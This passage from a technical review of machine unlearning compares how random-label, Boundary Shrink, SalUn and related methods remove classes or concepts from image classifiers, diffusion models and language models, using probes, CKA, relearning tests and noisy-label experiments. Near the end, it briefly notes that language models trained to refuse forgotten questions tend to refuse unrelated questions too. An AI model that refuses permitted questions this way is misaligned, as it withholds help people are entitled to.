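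The two measures can disagree because CKA on the forget set leaves out the distance from the airplanes to the ships or birds, which is most of what a probe uses. CKA compares airplanes only with other airplanes, after subtracting their average.

Suppose four photographs lie far from every other class in both a retrained and an unlearned network. The retrained network places the first two together and the last two together, so their positions relative to their average are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The unlearned network pairs the first with the third and the second with the fourth, which gives $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. The CKA between these arrangements is exactly 0, yet a probe can perfectly separate the four photographs from the other classes in either network.

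Random labels would tend to cause this kind of rearrangement. A retrained network places airplane images near the classes they resemble, some near ships and others near birds. Training on random labels pushes the network toward the same flat output for every airplane, which removes those differences while keeping the images clustered together.

CKA and the probe also rank two other methods in the experiment in opposite orders, so an audit's ranking of them would depend on which measure it used. SCRUB, which trains a network to depart from its original outputs on the forget set, had a probe accuracy of 46.02%, almost the same as retraining, and a CKA of 0.517. POUR-P, which projects out part of the representation, had a better CKA of 0.627 but a probe accuracy of 83.38%.

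Training settings may explain why the two teams' networks changed by such different amounts. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, apparently with ordinary gradient descent and momentum. Yong and colleagues trained for five epochs at 0.001 with Adam. Adam rescales small gradients, so the feature extractor can keep changing after the gradients from the forget set have become very small. Gao and colleagues did not measure CKA, so it isn't certain that their networks kept the original arrangement of features.

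### Three very different baselines

The retrained networks differ even more than the unlearned ones. In a similar test, Jeon and colleagues froze the feature extractor and trained a new head on a random 2% of CIFAR-10, or 1,000 images. The table compares all three experiments for one forgotten class.

| Experiment | Training of the new classifier | Retrained | Random labels | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
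| Gao and colleagues | All the data | 77.35% | 92.49% | 15 points |
| Yong and colleagues | All the data, ten epochs | 45.14% | 74.68% | 30 points |
| Jeon and colleagues | 2% of the data | At most 41% | Over 82% | Over 41 points |

The choice of class can't account for the 32-point gap between the first two baselines. Yong and colleagues tested only airplanes, but Gao and colleagues tested all ten classes and found a standard deviation of just 4.6 points. Pretraining should have had the opposite effect, because Yong and colleagues started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which ought to provide more general features.

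The most likely cause is a difference in how thoroughly each team trained the probe. Yong and colleagues used ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, while Gao and colleagues don't list their probe settings. When a class is well separated in the representation, a probe can learn to detect it quickly, even from a few examples. Detecting a faint combination of features takes more data or training, so a probe with too little of either misses much of what a retrained network encodes.

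A thorough probe therefore measures whether someone could recover the class at all, while a limited one measures how easily they could do so. With both kinds of probe, the CIFAR-10 class was more recoverable after random-label unlearning than after retraining. The size of that difference depends too much on the probe to compare across papers.

### Boundary Shrink and the damage to other classes

Boundary Shrink came within about four points of the retrained network under the airplane probe, but this is weak evidence of selective forgetting because the probe scored only 85.19% on the other nine classes, against 98.26% for retraining. A new head trained on the correct labels could not repair the damage, so the feature extractor must have become worse. UNSIR's probe accuracy on airplanes was also fairly close to retraining, at 54.18%, but it was only 23.91% on the classes UNSIR should have kept.

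CKA gives a similar result. The similarity between the network's representations of airplanes and a retrained network's fell from 0.580 before unlearning to 0.443 after Boundary Shrink, so by this measure unlearning made the match worse.

Yong and colleagues also measured how unlearning moved the average representation of each set of images. They used the cosine to compare the direction of this shift with the direction of the shift from the original network to a retrained one. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite.

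| Network | Airplanes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Another retrained network | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.884 | −0.281 |
| "Amnesiac" | 0.767 | 0.278 |
| UNSIR | 0.703 | 0.144 |

The values for airplanes are high partly because all the shifts start from the same point, so any two networks that move the airplanes away from it will partly agree. Even UNSIR, which wrecked the network, scored 0.703. The values for the other classes also call for caution, since two properly retrained networks agree only moderately there. But Boundary Shrink moved those classes somewhat against the direction of retraining, and about 4.6 times as far as retraining did, which is consistent with the loss of accuracy under the probe.

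To check whether such differences could be due to chance, Yong and colleagues computed the normal range among their ten retrained networks for six measures of similarity and direction. An eleventh retrained network fell within the range on five measures and gave an inconclusive result on the sixth. Boundary Shrink and "Amnesiac" fell outside it on all six. The ten retrainings took less than one GPU-hour altogether, so the check is practical for research on small networks. It shows that an unlearned network differs from retrained ones, but not that the difference is information about the forgotten class.

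The damage may also be specific to this experiment. In MUBox, the same architecture stayed accurate on the retained classes after Boundary Shrink, so probing its features could give quite different results.

### Forgetting a hundred ImageNet classes

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* studies the question at a much larger scale by removing 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It compares random labels with pseudo-labels, which assign each forgotten image to the most probable remaining class, and trains on only the forget set in both cases. The pseudo-labels closely resemble those of Boundary Shrink but need no search across the decision boundary.

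The study measures the representation on other image collections, including Office-Home (everyday objects) and CUB (200 bird species). Besides CKA, it uses a nearest-neighbour test that labels each image by a vote among the five labelled images with the most similar representations.

| Network | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA to retrained, objects / birds | Neighbour accuracy, objects / birds |
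|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.898 / 0.821 | 80.3% / 43.4% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 1.000 / 1.000 | 77.3% / 36.9% |
| Random labels | 6.3% | 14.3% | 0.063 / 0.058 | 44.0% / 8.0% |
| Pseudo-labels | 1.0% | 79.5% | 0.916 / 0.847 | 80.3% / 43.3% |

On ImageNet, random labels destroyed most of the representation. The network became far worse at distinguishing objects and birds in general, and it lost most of its accuracy on the 900 classes it was supposed to keep. But on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues found that random labels left even the forgotten class nearly intact. The ImageNet training used about 128,000 relabelled images and no correctly labelled ones to preserve the features, so it could keep changing weights that every class shares.

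Pseudo-labels had the opposite result. They removed the forgotten classes almost completely from the network's outputs, but the neighbour accuracies stayed within 0.1 points of the original network's. The nearest neighbours of an image related to the forgotten classes were also much the same kinds of image in both networks. The most probable remaining class is usually close by in the representation, so the network can learn the new label with only a small adjustment.

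This makes it less likely that nearest-class labels caused the damage in the Boundary Shrink experiment on airplanes. One difference is that each ImageNet batch could draw on 100 varied classes instead of one. If all-airplane batches distorted the running averages in batch normalisation, a more varied forget set would reduce the problem.

The CKA values overstate the remaining gap, because the score of 1.000 comes from comparing the retrained network with itself. A second retrained network would score lower. Forgetting randomly chosen classes is an easier test, because similar classes usually remain among the other 900, so the original and retrained networks have similar representations even before unlearning.

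The study therefore adds a harder test that removes the 100 to 300 ImageNet classes most similar to those in one of the other collections. As more classes were removed, the output scores for pseudo-labels stayed high, but the representation score fell. Without the similar classes, the retrained network could not learn some features that the unlearned network kept.

### What to expect from Boundary Expanding

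None of these four studies tested Boundary Expanding. It trains the network to separate the forgotten class from all the others, which is some reason to expect a high probe score. Just before the engineer deletes the shadow output, its row of weights $w_s$ is a linear classifier for that class.

Deleting the shadow class's row leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so a probe can learn the same row again. Suppose the shadow class had the highest logit on 98% of the forget set. A probe that used $w_s$ and $b_s$ for the forgotten class, and the old rows for the other classes, would classify at least 98% of the forget set correctly.

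This argument has a gap because Boundary Expanding trains only on forgotten images. The shadow output could score highest on them simply because its offset $b_s$ had grown, and it would then also score highest on many retained images. In that case, its row would contain little information about which images belong to the forgotten class. To find out whether this happens, a researcher would have to probe the network on both forgotten and retained images and compare the result with a retrained reference.

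## Which layers change, and how easily the class returns

Researchers have let only some of a network's weights change during unlearning to find out which ones stop it from predicting the forgotten class. A probe can show that the network still separates that class from the others, but it can't identify the weights responsible for the change in predictions.

### Changing only the classifier head

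Gao and colleagues ran random-label unlearning once on all the weights and once on the classifier head with the feature extractor frozen. Each cell below gives forget accuracy, then retain accuracy, on test images.

| Classes removed | All weights change | Only the head changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 0.00% / 92.93% | 0.00% / 93.39% |
| CIFAR-10, three | 0.00% / 94.14% | 0.00% / 94.56% |
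| CIFAR-100, one | 0.00% / 72.33% | 0.20% / 73.87% |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 0.00% / 72.19% | 2.32% / 74.09% |

Training only the head made the network forget the class almost as completely as training all the weights did, and kept slightly more retain accuracy every time. It can't have removed anything from the representation, because it left the feature extractor unchanged. Training all the weights removed little from the representation either, since a probe could still identify the CIFAR-10 class almost as well as before.

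Training only the head can make a network forget a class even without false labels. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the head alone on the retain set, forget accuracy fell to zero in all four settings. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same data left it at 47.67% for one CIFAR-10 class. This is probably because training on each retained image slightly lowers the forgotten class's logit, and with the features frozen, only the head's weights can change to lower it.

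### Why turning one row is enough

Gao and colleagues explain the result with neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When a classifier trains until it makes almost no errors on its training data, the images of each class end up with nearly the same representation, the class mean. The class means spread as far apart as possible, and each row of the head points towards its class's mean. Measured from their common centre, the means of $K$ classes all have the same length, and any two have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, so the means of three classes are 120 degrees apart.

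Suppose the representations stay fixed and gradient ascent unlearns class $k$. Gao and colleagues derive that the head's rows become

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\,\mu_i + \beta\,\mu_k \quad (i \neq k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean of class $k$, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's row turns to point directly away from its own mean, and every other row leans towards that mean.

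For example, suppose three classes have means of length 1 and the classifier's rows equal those means. An image of class 1 has logits of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Changing the first row to $-0.5\mu_1$ and adding $0.75\mu_1$ to each of the others leaves the images' representations unchanged, but the class 1 image now has logits of −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the network no longer gives the old answer. An image of class 2 now has logits of 0.25, 0.625 and −0.875, so the network still classifies it correctly.

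The proof covers only gradient ascent with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For random labels, Gao and colleagues merely state that a similar argument holds. The random-label gradient supports them. Let $\rho$ be the strength of the weight decay, $p$ the probability that the finished head gives class $k$ on forgotten images, and $p'$ the same probability on retained images. If the random labels average out and both halves of the loss count equally, the row settles at

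$$w_k = -\frac{1}{\rho}\left(p - \frac{p'}{K-1}\right)\mu_k .$$

With three or more classes, the bracket is positive at the minimum, so this row also points away from its class mean. The formula for gradient ascent has $1-p$ in place of $p$. Since $p$ is close to zero after successful unlearning, random labels should leave a much shorter row than gradient ascent does.

Representations move in real networks, so Gao and colleagues also measured how far each row's direction was from that of its class mean. After the network unlearned one CIFAR-10 class, this distance had grown for the forgotten class and stayed about the same for the others. This fits the theory, but the theory can't fully describe every network trained on random labels. In the "Amnesiac" network of Yong and colleagues, which probably used relabelling, the representations of airplanes barely resembled the original ones.

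### Tying the head to the class means

Gao and colleagues designed their class-mean head so that forgetting would not be confined to the last layer. The head's rows stay fixed within each epoch, so training can lower a class's logit only by changing the representations.

With the class-mean head, however, the network gives the old answer much more often. Besides the 80.70% for one CIFAR-10 class, random labels left forget accuracies of about 55% on CIFAR-100 and 22% on TinyImageNet, compared with 1% or less for an ordinary head. Retain accuracy rose by 1.3 points for one CIFAR-10 class but fell by 3.5 points for one TinyImageNet class. The class-mean head worked better with UNSIR. Together they gave 12.91% forget accuracy, 31.16% probe accuracy and 91.79% retain accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class.

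Forget accuracy stays high partly because the recomputed head includes a row for the forgotten class, built from its correctly labelled images. Each update realigns that row with the images' current features. Deleting the row after training would reduce forget accuracy to zero and keep any changes training made to the features.

### Lowering one number

Lowering a class's bias, the constant the head adds to that class's logit, makes the class less likely on every image. If the earlier photograph has logits of 4 for automobile, 2 for truck and 1 for ship, subtracting 3 from the automobile bias changes the prediction to truck.

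Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that several unlearning methods push the forgotten class's bias well below zero. They measured this in a five-layer convolutional network that had unlearned CIFAR-10's cat class. When they lowered only this bias by hand, accuracy on the forgotten class also fell substantially.

The retrained network's bias also shifted strongly, as expected for a class that never appears as a label, so a negative bias doesn't mean that unlearning has failed. But the bias test shows that forget accuracy can fall even when little in the network changes.

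Another of their baselines changes no weights and only blocks the network from outputting the forgotten class. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this filter had a forget accuracy of 0% and a retain accuracy of 86.82%. Random labels and retraining also had forget accuracies of 0%, with retain accuracies of 86.32% and 85.96%, so these measures can't distinguish unlearning from an output filter.

### Does it matter which weights the mask selects?

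Habbati and colleagues tested whether SalUn's choice of weights, those with the largest forget-set gradients, matters for class forgetting. They trained ResNet-18 with either SalUn's saliency mask, a random mask of the same size, or no mask, keeping the random-label loss, learning rate and schedule the same. They repeated this for ten classes on each dataset, with three random seeds.

All three versions reduced forget accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10. Habbati and colleagues used a five-image test to see what remained in the representation. The test averages the representations of five images of the forgotten class and checks whether other images of that class lie closest to the average. The table also includes a version that trains only the early layers.

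| Network | Five-image test, CIFAR-10 | Five-image test, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Early layers only | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask were statistically equivalent to within five points. On CIFAR-100, the five-image test results varied too much between classes to establish whether the three were equivalent. But linear-probe results differed by at most 0.6 points on either dataset, which is good evidence that the choice of weights made no difference to what the representation kept.

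All three versions also classified most images from each forgotten CIFAR-10 class as the same wrong class. So similarity between classes still influenced the predictions, even though random labels push the model towards equal probabilities for all the wrong classes.

The experiment doesn't cover scattered examples, where Fan and colleagues had found SalUn's advantage over plain random labels. The mask may still help there.

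### Are the gradients really concentrated in late layers?

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to where the gradients are concentrated. ResNet-18 has four groups of layers between its input layer and its head. Before unlearning, the last two groups and the head accounted for about 92% of the squared norm of the forget-set gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. For the gradient of the random-label loss, the shares were 99% and 89%. Any mask would therefore leave most of the change in the same late layers. After unlearning, the representations in the first three groups were still close to the original network's, while those in the last group had changed substantially.

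The 92% is close to what an evenly spread gradient would give, because those layers contain about 94% of ResNet-18's weights. The 99% for random labels on CIFAR-10 suggests some concentration, but a simpler explanation for the equivalence is that even a random half of the weights includes about half of every large layer, which is plenty for learning the false labels.

The claim that the masks for different classes overlap heavily is also too strong. On CIFAR-10, the masks for two classes shared about 57% of their selected weights, while two random masks would share 50%, so the masks vary considerably between classes. The ablation is more convincing because it shows that this variation hardly affects what remains.

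### Forcing the change into early layers

In the "early layers only" version, Habbati and colleagues froze the last group and the head, so about a quarter of the weights could change. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, which shows that forgetting did not depend on changing the late layers. On CIFAR-100, it typically took two or three epochs instead of one. The early layers had changed the signals entering the frozen part of the network enough to change its predictions.

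On CIFAR-10, the linear probe identified 96.8% of the forgotten class's images after early-layer training and 98.0% with the saliency mask, compared with 91.8% after retraining. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 92.2%, 92.5% and 87.4%. Random labels can thus remove a class from the outputs whether training changes only the head or leaves it unchanged, but the representation still separates the class more clearly than a retrained network's does.

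The five-image test gave different results on CIFAR-100. Early-layer training left the score at 59.0%, not far below the original network's 67.9%, whereas the saliency mask lowered it to 25.5%, the same as retraining. An audit that used only this test would pass the saliency-mask network, even though the class was still easy to detect with the probe.

### How quickly the class comes back

A relearning test measures how easily a network recovers a forgotten class with a little more training. Yong and colleagues took networks that had unlearned CIFAR-10's airplane class, fine-tuned them on five airplane images, and counted the epochs until they recognised 90% of the airplanes in the test set. SSD shrinks weights that are especially important to the forget set, and POUR-D trains the network to remove part of its representation. The table includes each network's linear-probe accuracy on airplanes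 before relearning.

| Network | Probe accuracy | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Retain accuracy on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 45.14% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.89–57.71% |
| "Amnesiac" | 74.68% | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| SSD | 70.24% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.07–82.63% |
| POUR-D | 70.24% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.79–78.01% |
| SCRUB | 46.02% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |

The "Amnesiac" network was harder to retrain on airplanes than most networks that had never seen one. The probe still separated its airplanes much better than the reference's, so it had not lost all knowledge of them. The false labels may have taught the network not to label these images "airplane", and five examples may be too few to undo that. There were also only three runs, and longer training might have changed the result.

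SCRUB's fast recovery is misleading because the network no longer classified any retained test images correctly. A network that labels every image an airplane would also pass the 90% threshold. SSD and POUR-D provide better evidence of leftover knowledge, since they recovered faster than the reference and kept most of their accuracy on other classes.

### Relearning without any real images

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, asked whether a class can return when the auditor has only the unlearned network. Their audit uses no real images and changes only the head. They score the result as

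$$\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f},$$

where $R_f$ is the rise in forget accuracy and $R_r$ is 1 minus any fall in retain accuracy. If forget accuracy rises by 60 points and retain accuracy falls by 5, the score is 0.74. The excess is the difference from the score of a network retrained without the same class.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 over ten forgotten classes per dataset. The accuracies are averages, but the scores and excesses are the highest for any single class.

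| Dataset | Network | Forget accuracy, before and after | Highest score | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained reference | 0% → 32.72% | 0.69 | – |
| | Random labels | 12.84% → 71.57% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| | Boundary Shrink | 12.98% → 70.48% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained reference | 0% → 46.70% | 0.86 | – |
| | Random labels | 2.70% → 81.90% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| | Boundary Shrink | 2.60% → 82.00% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
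| TinyImageNet | Retrained reference | 0% → 39.40% | 0.65 | – |
| | Random labels | 0.80% → 49.60% | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| | Boundary Shrink | 3.40% → 24.80% | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The highest score and the largest excess can come from different classes, so the averages are a better guide. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the averages ended 35 to 39 points above the reference after both kinds of unlearning. This gap is the evidence of leftover knowledge, rather than the score alone, because even a network that never saw the class recovers part of it. Random labels and Boundary Shrink gave nearly identical results on these datasets, which suggests that the choice of false label mattered little.

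Boundary Shrink looks more resistant than retraining in one test on TinyImageNet but less resistant in another. In the second test, which used five real images of the forgotten class, average forget accuracy reached 48.20% after Boundary Shrink and 59.20% after random labels, compared with 4.20% for the reference.

Removing several classes at once widened the gap between random-label unlearning and the reference. After the source-free audit, forget accuracy was 40.80% for random labels and 0% for the reference with five CIFAR-100 classes removed, and 42.20% and 0% with ten. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that retrained networks separate missing classes less well when more are missing. However, Dehghani and colleagues warn that their audit is more fragile with several classes, because the class each artificial example should represent has to be inferred. The zero scores may therefore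 just reflect errors in that step.

A forgotten class sometimes returns even when nobody is trying to restore it. Hatami and colleagues used random labels to remove nine CIFAR-10 classes one after another. Accuracy on the most recently removed class was always 0%, but average accuracy over all the removed classes rose to 44.5% after the second round and 78.0% after the ninth, so accuracy on the earlier classes must have averaged almost 90%. This may be a flaw in the experiment, since the same results would appear if each round restarted from the original network or put the earlier classes back among the correctly labelled data.

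### Does easy probing predict easy relearning?

One can compare the probe results from Gao and colleagues with the average forget accuracy that Dehghani and colleagues measured after their source-free audit. Both teams removed one class from ResNet-18 networks, but each trained its own networks.

| Network | CIFAR-10: probe | CIFAR-10: after audit | CIFAR-100: probe | CIFAR-100: after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
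| NegGrad+ | 67.09% | 23.07% | 67.20% | 69.30% |
| SCRUB | 74.79% | 33.18% | 72.40% | 75.00% |
| Retrained reference | 77.35% | 32.72% | 85.20% | 46.70% |
| Random labels | 92.49% | 71.57% | 79.00% | 81.90% |
| SalUn | 92.57% | 80.92% | 77.80% | 35.70% |

On CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the networks almost identically, as expected, since both tests freeze the feature extractor and change only the head. On CIFAR-100, their rankings differ for the retrained reference and SalUn. The probe uses many labelled images, so it can find combinations of features that the audit's artificial examples miss. Differences in training may also matter, especially for SalUn, since Habbati and colleagues found no effect of its mask when everything else was equal.

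Probe accuracy poorly predicted how easily a model relearned the class from five images. SSD and POUR-D had the same probe accuracy, but POUR-D's successful runs needed about half as many epochs. "Amnesiac" had the highest probe accuracy in that experiment but never recovered the class.

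## Noisy labels, image generators and language models

Most experiments so far gave false labels to correctly labelled images. Engineers can also use unlearning to repair a network trained on mislabelled data, where a random label replaces a wrong one. Image generators and language models differ more from the networks in those experiments, because they don't choose from a short list of classes.

### Replacing labels that were already wrong

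Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, compared five unlearning methods for correcting mislabelled training data. They corrupted some labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, then treated the mislabelled images as the forget set and unlearned them for ten epochs. The methods were random labels, SalUn, gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the correctly labelled images alone, and MUNBa, whose updates are meant to serve both forgetting and retention. They measured running time and accuracy on clean test images, but not membership inference.

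The label errors followed three patterns. Symmetric noise assigns wrong labels at random, asymmetric noise replaces a label with that of a similar class, and instance-dependent noise produces errors that depend on the image's content. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Fine-tuning | Random labels | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 50% | 87.93% | 88.97% | 88.96% |
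| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 80% | 76.79% | 76.07% | 76.19% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, 40% | 92.79% | 92.39% | 92.58% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 80% | 36.48% | 32.09% | 30.70% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent, 30% | 61.43% | 65.08% | 64.70% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent, 50% | 62.62% | 63.92% | 63.37% |

Random labels beat plain fine-tuning in 12 of these 15 settings, but usually by about a point or less, which is too little to distinguish reliably from chance with three runs. The largest lead was 3.65 points, under instance-dependent noise. When this kind of noise made half of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, random labels came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10.

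Random labels do little harm here because they push the network away from the wrong label, as do the correctly labelled examples in the retain set. Suppose 40% of truck photographs are labelled "automobile" and the network can't distinguish them from the other trucks. Its loss on the original data is lowest at a probability of 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for automobile. Santana and Cordeiro draw the new labels from all the classes, so with ten classes the loss after relabelling is lowest at 0.64 for truck and 0.04 for each other class. If the forget set's labels had been correct, the random labels would have pushed against the retain set.

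With symmetric noise, the old labels were already random, so drawing new ones leaves the data about as noisy as before. The benefit must come from breaking the link between each image and the label the network memorised for it, since ten epochs may be too few to memorise another. When 80% of the labels are wrong, most of the images used for unlearning still have random labels, which may be why fine-tuning on the clean 20% did better on CIFAR-100.

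Santana and Cordeiro also used Food-101N, a collection of 310,009 food photographs with an estimated 20% of labels wrong. The original model's test accuracy was 71.30%, which rose to 72.84% after fine-tuning, 73.10% after random-label unlearning and 74.19% after retraining. Random-label unlearning took 41 minutes, compared with 422 for retraining. They ran each method only once, so the 0.26-point difference between random-label unlearning and fine-tuning means little.

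Their most surprising result came from adding CIFAR-100 images, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, to CIFAR-10 under arbitrary labels. When the added images made up 60% of the data, the network trained on the mixture scored 95.11%, while one retrained without them scored 90.98%. They conclude that unlearning can be counterproductive in this case. But the network trained on the mixture also scored exactly 95.11% when the added images made up 30% of the data, and a retrained network scored only 75.64% in another setting that should have left it just as many clean images, about 20,000. The experiment's design doesn't explain the identical scores or the low one, so the conclusion needs a repeat experiment.

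In practice, someone has to find the wrong labels first, and will flag some correct ones by mistake. The study did not test the effect of these mistakes. They should harm fine-tuning less than random-label unlearning, because fine-tuning only leaves the flagged image out, while random-label unlearning trains the network on a label that is probably false.

### False targets in image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a prompt. To train the model, engineers add known noise $\epsilon$ to an image to get $x_t$, then teach the network to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and the prompt $c$. The class is part of the input, so there is no output label to falsify.

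Fan and colleagues therefore falsify the target. SalUn's loss for a forgotten prompt $c$ is

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c)\big\|^2,$$

where $c'$ is a different prompt. To remove airplanes, the engineer takes a noisy airplane image, computes the network's noise prediction for the prompt "truck", and trains its prediction for "airplane" to match. After enough images and noise levels, the prompt "airplane" should produce what "truck" produces. As printed, the loss would fall just as well if "truck" started producing airplanes, so SalUn also trains on the retain set to keep the other prompts in place.

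This target is reasonable, since a generator that Fan and colleagues retrained without airplanes also drew unrelated images when prompted for one. However, the loss only changes what the network draws in response to the word "airplane", and doesn't require it to lose the ability to draw one.

In the 2023 SalUn experiments, plain random labels damaged the images of other classes. SalUn's mask avoided much of this damage in the published samples, while a random mask produced some noisy images. SalUn then removed each of ten object classes in turn from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. On average, a separate classifier classified 99.82% of the images generated for the removed class as something else. Image quality on other prompts remained good by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images; lower is better. Retraining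 Stable Diffusion would have taken too much compute, so there was no retrained model to use as a reference.

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested the damage more thoroughly by comparing 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods had removed nudity. They took 200 prompts that led the original model to produce nudity, wrote a harmless counterpart to each, such as "a man" for "a naked man", and scored how well the resulting images matched the new prompts. They also checked whether the models could draw one or two requested objects. ACE and UCE are other removal methods.

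| Model | Nudity removed | Match to harmless prompts | One object | Two objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.273 | 0.925 | 0.351 | 17.87 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.070 | 0.328 | 0.035 | 22.97 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.233 | 0.938 | 0.343 | 18.34 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.268 | 0.928 | 0.268 | 18.24 |

SalUn removed all the nudity, but the model also lost most of its ability to follow a prompt. Its images often had repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. FID, the metric used in 2023, rose only moderately because it doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt, so it could easily have missed this damage. ACE removed almost as much nudity with little loss, so the damage is avoidable.

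SalUn can also remove too little. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that SalUn reached a removal rate of only 10.83% when removing several concepts at once, even after 30 epochs, while the paper's own method reached 98.33%. One suggested cause is that SalUn adds up the gradients of all the concepts before choosing which weights to change, so opposing gradients cancel out.

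Lin and colleagues describe using meaningless output, rather than another concept, as the false target when a generator receives a forgotten condition. They used random-label unlearning to remove two of four artistic styles from an image generator, and one of five speakers from a voice-recognition network. The styles no longer appeared in the sample images, and the forgotten speaker's representations overlapped with those of two others. But they froze the original weights $W_0$ and trained only a small added matrix product $BA$, so the network used $W_0 + BA$. Deleting $BA$ restores the original network, so the method suppresses a behaviour on a device rather than erasing data from it.

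### Mismatched answers in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss on an answer is the sum of the cross-entropy losses on the answer's tokens. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, adapted random labels by pairing each unwanted question $x$ with answers to unrelated questions. If $Y$ is a set of such answers, the loss is

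$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. They combined this mismatch loss with gradient ascent on the unwanted answers and a term that kept the model's predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original's. Their goal was to stop unwanted answers, and they accepted nonsense in their place.

On OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the share of harmful answers fell from 47% to 1% with ascent alone and to 6% when Yao and colleagues added mismatched answers. On the larger Llama 2, it fell from 54% to 2% with ascent alone and to 1% with mismatched answers added. For all three language models tested, the version with mismatched answers scored higher on an automated rating of answer quality on ordinary questions. They suggest that training on grammatical sentences, even irrelevant ones, helps the model keep writing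 properly. But when the task was to remove the text of a Harry Potter novel, the quality ratings were slightly lower with mismatched answers. Yao and colleagues never tested the mismatch loss without ascent, so its own effect on forgetting is unknown.

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, retested the combined method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They removed two authors and tested whether the unlearned model's outputs differed from those of a model trained without those authors. A p-value near 1 means the test detected no difference.

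| Model | p-value, ascent alone | p-value, Yao and colleagues' method | General ability, original | General ability, ascent alone | General ability, Yao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0068 | 0.0030 | 0.624 | 0.599 | 0.600 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0541 | 0.0068 | 0.511 | 0.485 | 0.185 |
| Phi-1.5B | 0.0541 | 0.0143 | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.511 |

The combined method was further from the reference than ascent alone on every model, and OPT-2.7B also lost most of its general ability. The p-values are only a rough guide because there were just 40 questions to forget, but these results give no reason to add mismatched answers.

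### Why a long answer has no class boundary

An image classifier with ten classes has nine possible wrong answers, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, many of which state the same fact. Two tokens can still tie for the highest logit at a given step, but one needn't lead to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. After "Stephen King was born in", the runner-up to "Portland" might be "the", as in "the city of Portland". Boundary Shrink's rule would then train the model on a different wording of the fact it was meant to forget. Text classifiers are an exception because they choose from a fixed list.

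Yao and colleagues had a related problem with gradient ascent. The loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful responses until about 1,000 batches. The loss covers only the listed answers, and the model could still give other harmful ones. Models could also learn to respond to a prompt's format and ignore its topic if the unwanted examples were questions and the ordinary ones were passages from books.

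Pang and colleagues address the lack of classes by building a small set for each question. The answer to forget is one "class", and the others are answers to similar retained questions or replies such as "I don't know". They can then apply the negative label smoothing that Di and colleagues used for images. The best setting raised the p-value on OPT-2.7B from 0.0541 to 0.4046 and slightly reduced general ability, but no setting improved the p-value on Llama 2.

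Refusals are the nearest equivalent to Boundary Expanding's shadow class, since every forgotten question gets the same kind of new answer. But engineers can't delete refusals afterwards as they can the shadow class, and models trained to refuse tend to refuse unrelated questions too.

### Random tokens and invented facts

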